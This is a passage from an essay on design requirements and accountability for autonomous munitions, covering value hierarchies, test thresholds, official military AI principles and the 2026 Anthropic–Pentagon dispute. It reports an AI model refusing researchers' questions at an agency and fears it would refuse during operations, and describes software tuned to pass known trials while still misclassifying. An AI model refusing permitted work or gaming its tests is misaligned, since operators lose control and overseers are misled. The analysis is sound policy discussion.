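Verdiesen and colleagues recommend setting out values, norms and design requirements in a value hierarchy, so that everyone can see and dispute the judgements that lead from one to the next. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel illustrates the idea with European rules for laying hens. Animal welfare is the value, a norm derived from it is that hens should be able to perch, and the requirement is 15 centimetres of perch per hen. For the munition in the bus case, part of the hierarchy might look like this, with an extra column for the person who answers if the requirement is not met:

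| Value | Norm | Measurable requirement | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian life | The munition does not mistake loaded civilian vehicles for targets | It dives at none of 300 different loaded buses and lorries in trials | Head of the army's test office |
| Human control | It attacks only where and when the commander allowed | With satellite signals jammed, it stays inside the box in 999 of 1,000 simulated flights | Procurement officer who accepted it |
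| Comprehensibility | Operators know when it is likely to fail | Nine operators in ten sort at least 18 of 20 simulated launches correctly into safe and unsafe | Head of the training school |
| Honesty towards the families | The army can explain each strike | Investigators find the planted fault in 18 of 20 staged errors within 30 days | Programme manager who chose what the munition records |
| Honesty of the seller | The army sees every test that the manufacturer ran | The manufacturer hands over all results, and the army audits its files each year | Director of the manufacturer who signs for them |

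The numbers are invented, but each has a purpose. A test with no errors on 300 different vehicles would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate for such vehicles is below about 1 per cent. An operator who guessed would sort 18 or more of the 20 launches correctly only about once in 5,000 attempts. The test includes safe launches because an operator who refused every launch would otherwise get full marks.

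The requirement to explain strikes affects the hardware. This munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it has to send its last pictures, the target's score and its software version before impact. An army that wants radio silence will object, and an enemy may jam the signal. The designers might then add a recorder tough enough to survive the explosion, but the extra weight would reduce the munition's range.

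It is easy to fill the last column with people who lack the power to do what they answer for. If the head of the test office cannot stop a delivery, naming her only gives the army someone to blame. She can fairly answer for the trials if she has the money to run them and the authority to reject the munition. The director in the bottom row does not belong to the army. He is to blame if he hides results, but the army can't rely on him to confess, so the requirement includes an audit.

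A munition can also pass every test in the table and fail in ways the table leaves out. If engineers know that the trials will use loaded buses and lorries, they can train the software on those until it passes, and it may still attack a tractor pulling a hay wagon. The norm helps because a tester who knows that the 300 vehicles stand for "loaded civilian vehicles" can bring a hay wagon without asking anyone to rewrite the specification.

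### A simpler classifier that makes more mistakes

Requirements can conflict. Suppose the army can choose between two classifiers. The complex one leads to a wrong strike in 2 per cent of launches, and nobody can predict which ones. The simple one checks a short list of features, such as a folded mast and the number of axles. It leads to a wrong strike in 3 per cent of launches, but most of those strikes happen in conditions that operators can recognise in advance. Loaded vehicles are on the road during one launch in five, and the simple classifier leads to a wrong strike in 11 per cent of those launches and 1 per cent of the others.

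If operators always recognise the dangerous conditions and wait, the simple classifier's error rate falls from 3 to 1 per cent, half that of the complex one, but the army gives up a fifth of its launches. If operators overlook half of the dangerous occasions, the army gives up a tenth of its launches and the error rate is about 2.1 per cent, slightly worse than the complex classifier's 2 per cent. The simple classifier is safer only if operators recognise more than about 56 per cent of the dangerous occasions.

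The army therefore has to measure how well its operators use what they understand, because ranking the values cannot settle the matter. If operators use it badly and training does not help, the complex classifier kills fewer people. The army owes bereaved families a good explanation, but it would be better to prevent the deaths, and it would be hard to tell a family that their daughter died so that the army could explain her death more clearly.

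The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where none exists, particularly when the data come in meaningful categories. A simple, accurate classifier is harder to build for pictures than for tables of figures, but an army should at least have someone try before it concludes that it can't be done.

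### What official principles require

In February 2020 the US defence department adopted five principles requiring artificial intelligence to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that others can audit its methods and data sources. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for putting such principles into practice.

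NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, a website for professional education in the Australian Army. The principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, in a version dated 13 November 2024, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, which partly fills in the last column of the table.

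Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force than a list of principles. The version of 25 January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, it also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the nine-country aircraft experiment, was a Pentagon official in 2023. He told reporters that year that the directive "lays out requirements" and doesn't prohibit any particular system, Breaking Defense reported.

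On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would help in the version of the bus case where software draws a red frame and an officer gives the order, because whoever buys such software could no longer say that it only gives advice.

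The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The title nearly matches that of the 2014 abstract, and the commission likewise wants states to build responsibility into military AI from the start. Its advice is not binding. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, part of the same Dutch initiative, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

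All these documents state only general norms. An official could declare the munition in the bus case compliant with all of them or with none, because they don't define "appropriate" with a number. General documents can hardly set one, since the right error rate for a naval gun is wrong for a drone over farmland. Somebody therefore has to set the numbers for each weapon, and there is some evidence that this often does not happen.

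The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the six tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least first steps to follow them. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

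American doctrine has moved towards greater autonomy. Bloomberg reviewed an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting principles that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision says relying on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

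### Who writes the requirements

Noorman and Johnson argue that a robot's designers and developers also create its autonomy, by deciding which tasks to give it and which to leave to humans. On this view, people negotiate responsibility during development, and it does not simply follow from how clever the machine is. When the procurement officer in the bus case agreed that no person needed to check a match, he also removed the role of the person who might have checked it.

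This is a good answer to the claim that technology by itself creates responsibility gaps. It also explains why the last column of the table will be the most contested. The manufacturer will want a clause under which the user accepts responsibility for all classification errors. The ministry will want freedom to use the munition in the next war, wherever it is fought. Operators seldom take part in these negotiations, so they tend to end up with the duties nobody else wanted.

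People negotiate duties, though, not blame. A contract can make the operator responsible for checking the road, but it can't make him blameworthy for an error he had no means of noticing. If the parties agree to blame him anyway, they have only chosen a scapegoat. An army can guard against this by requiring each person in the last column to confirm, before the contract is signed, that the task is possible with the time and equipment available. It should also record who proposed each requirement and who weakened it, so that investigators can find out why a requirement for 300 vehicles became one for 50.

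The United States is changing who negotiates these requirements. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small office for unmanned systems will recommend investments, coordinate requirements with the armed services, and try out a way of buying weapons that brings together operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Involving operators is better than handing them a finished machine, but none of these groups represents people like the bus passengers. An army can hardly survey the inhabitants of a country it may one day attack, but it could consult aid workers, refugees from earlier wars and investigators who have examined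 wrongful strikes.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a supplier tried to set a requirement itself. Anthropic had provided its AI model Claude to the US defence department. During negotiations for a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using Claude for the surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

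In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. His objection was that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and he said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians. He added that the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

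The department held that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or infiltrate the armed forces' equipment. No American company had publicly received the label before. Anthropic sued on 9 March, alleging retaliation for its views on AI safety. The government replied that it had made the designation because Anthropic refused to accept contract terms.

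The courts have so far disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that its broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". She found Claude no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also pointed out that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to provide its technology, which would have treated it as essential.

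On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026), a law firm's account, explains that the majority read this statute as not requiring bad intent by the company. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse thought the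 full court would probably agree to it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Both sides worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that its model would attack when it should not, and the department feared that it would refuse when it should not. An army that wants to answer for its weapons has reason to care about both failures. A commander who doesn't know when his software will refuse an order lacks control of it, whether the refusal comes from a fault or from a company's policy. Part of this problem could be addressed by requiring the supplier to list the tasks its model refuses and the army to test that list. The requirement would also forbid giving the model a task on which lives depend if it might refuse.

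A specification can't resolve the rest of the disagreement, which is about authority. Companies don't answer to voters as governments do, which is a good reason not to let suppliers run a war. But a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a use it believes the product is unfit for without taking over the government's role. Engineers who know that a classifier confuses buses with radar vehicles would deserve blame if they sold it without disclosing this, so it would be odd to blame them also for disclosing it and refusing to sell.

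### Does careful design make bad weapons respectable?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons will distrust any attempt to turn responsibility into design requirements, because a munition with a value hierarchy, a test certificate and five named officers looks more acceptable than one without them, even if it should not exist. Because of the certificate, a parliament may agree to pay for the munition, or a commander may use it more freely.

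The method can lead to the conclusion that a weapon should not be built. Someone who shares Sparrow's concern about respect for the people a weapon kills could put human dignity at the top of the table and derive the norm that no machine may kill anyone unless a person has first looked at that particular target and decided to attack it. The munition in the bus case fails that requirement whatever its error rate, and better engineering can't fix this, because the munition's purpose is to select targets without human observation. People who reject the norm have to say why, and the debate should be about that norm.

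In practice, the army that wants the munition usually chooses the values, pays the designers and judges the test. After spending five years and a lot of money, it will be strongly tempted to relax a requirement. If the munition dives at a bus among the 300 test vehicles, somebody may suggest a retest with 50. Passing that retest without an error would show only that the error rate for such vehicles is below about 6 per cent, but the certificate might look the same.

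The objection is strong against armies that treat design requirements as a way to get a weapon approved. It is weaker if the army publishes the conditions for cancelling the project before it signs the contract, and leaves the decision to testers whose careers do not depend on the project. Dropping the requirements would not keep the munition out of service. The army would buy it based on a demonstration, as the ministry did in an earlier version of the story, without first testing it by driving a loaded bus past it.
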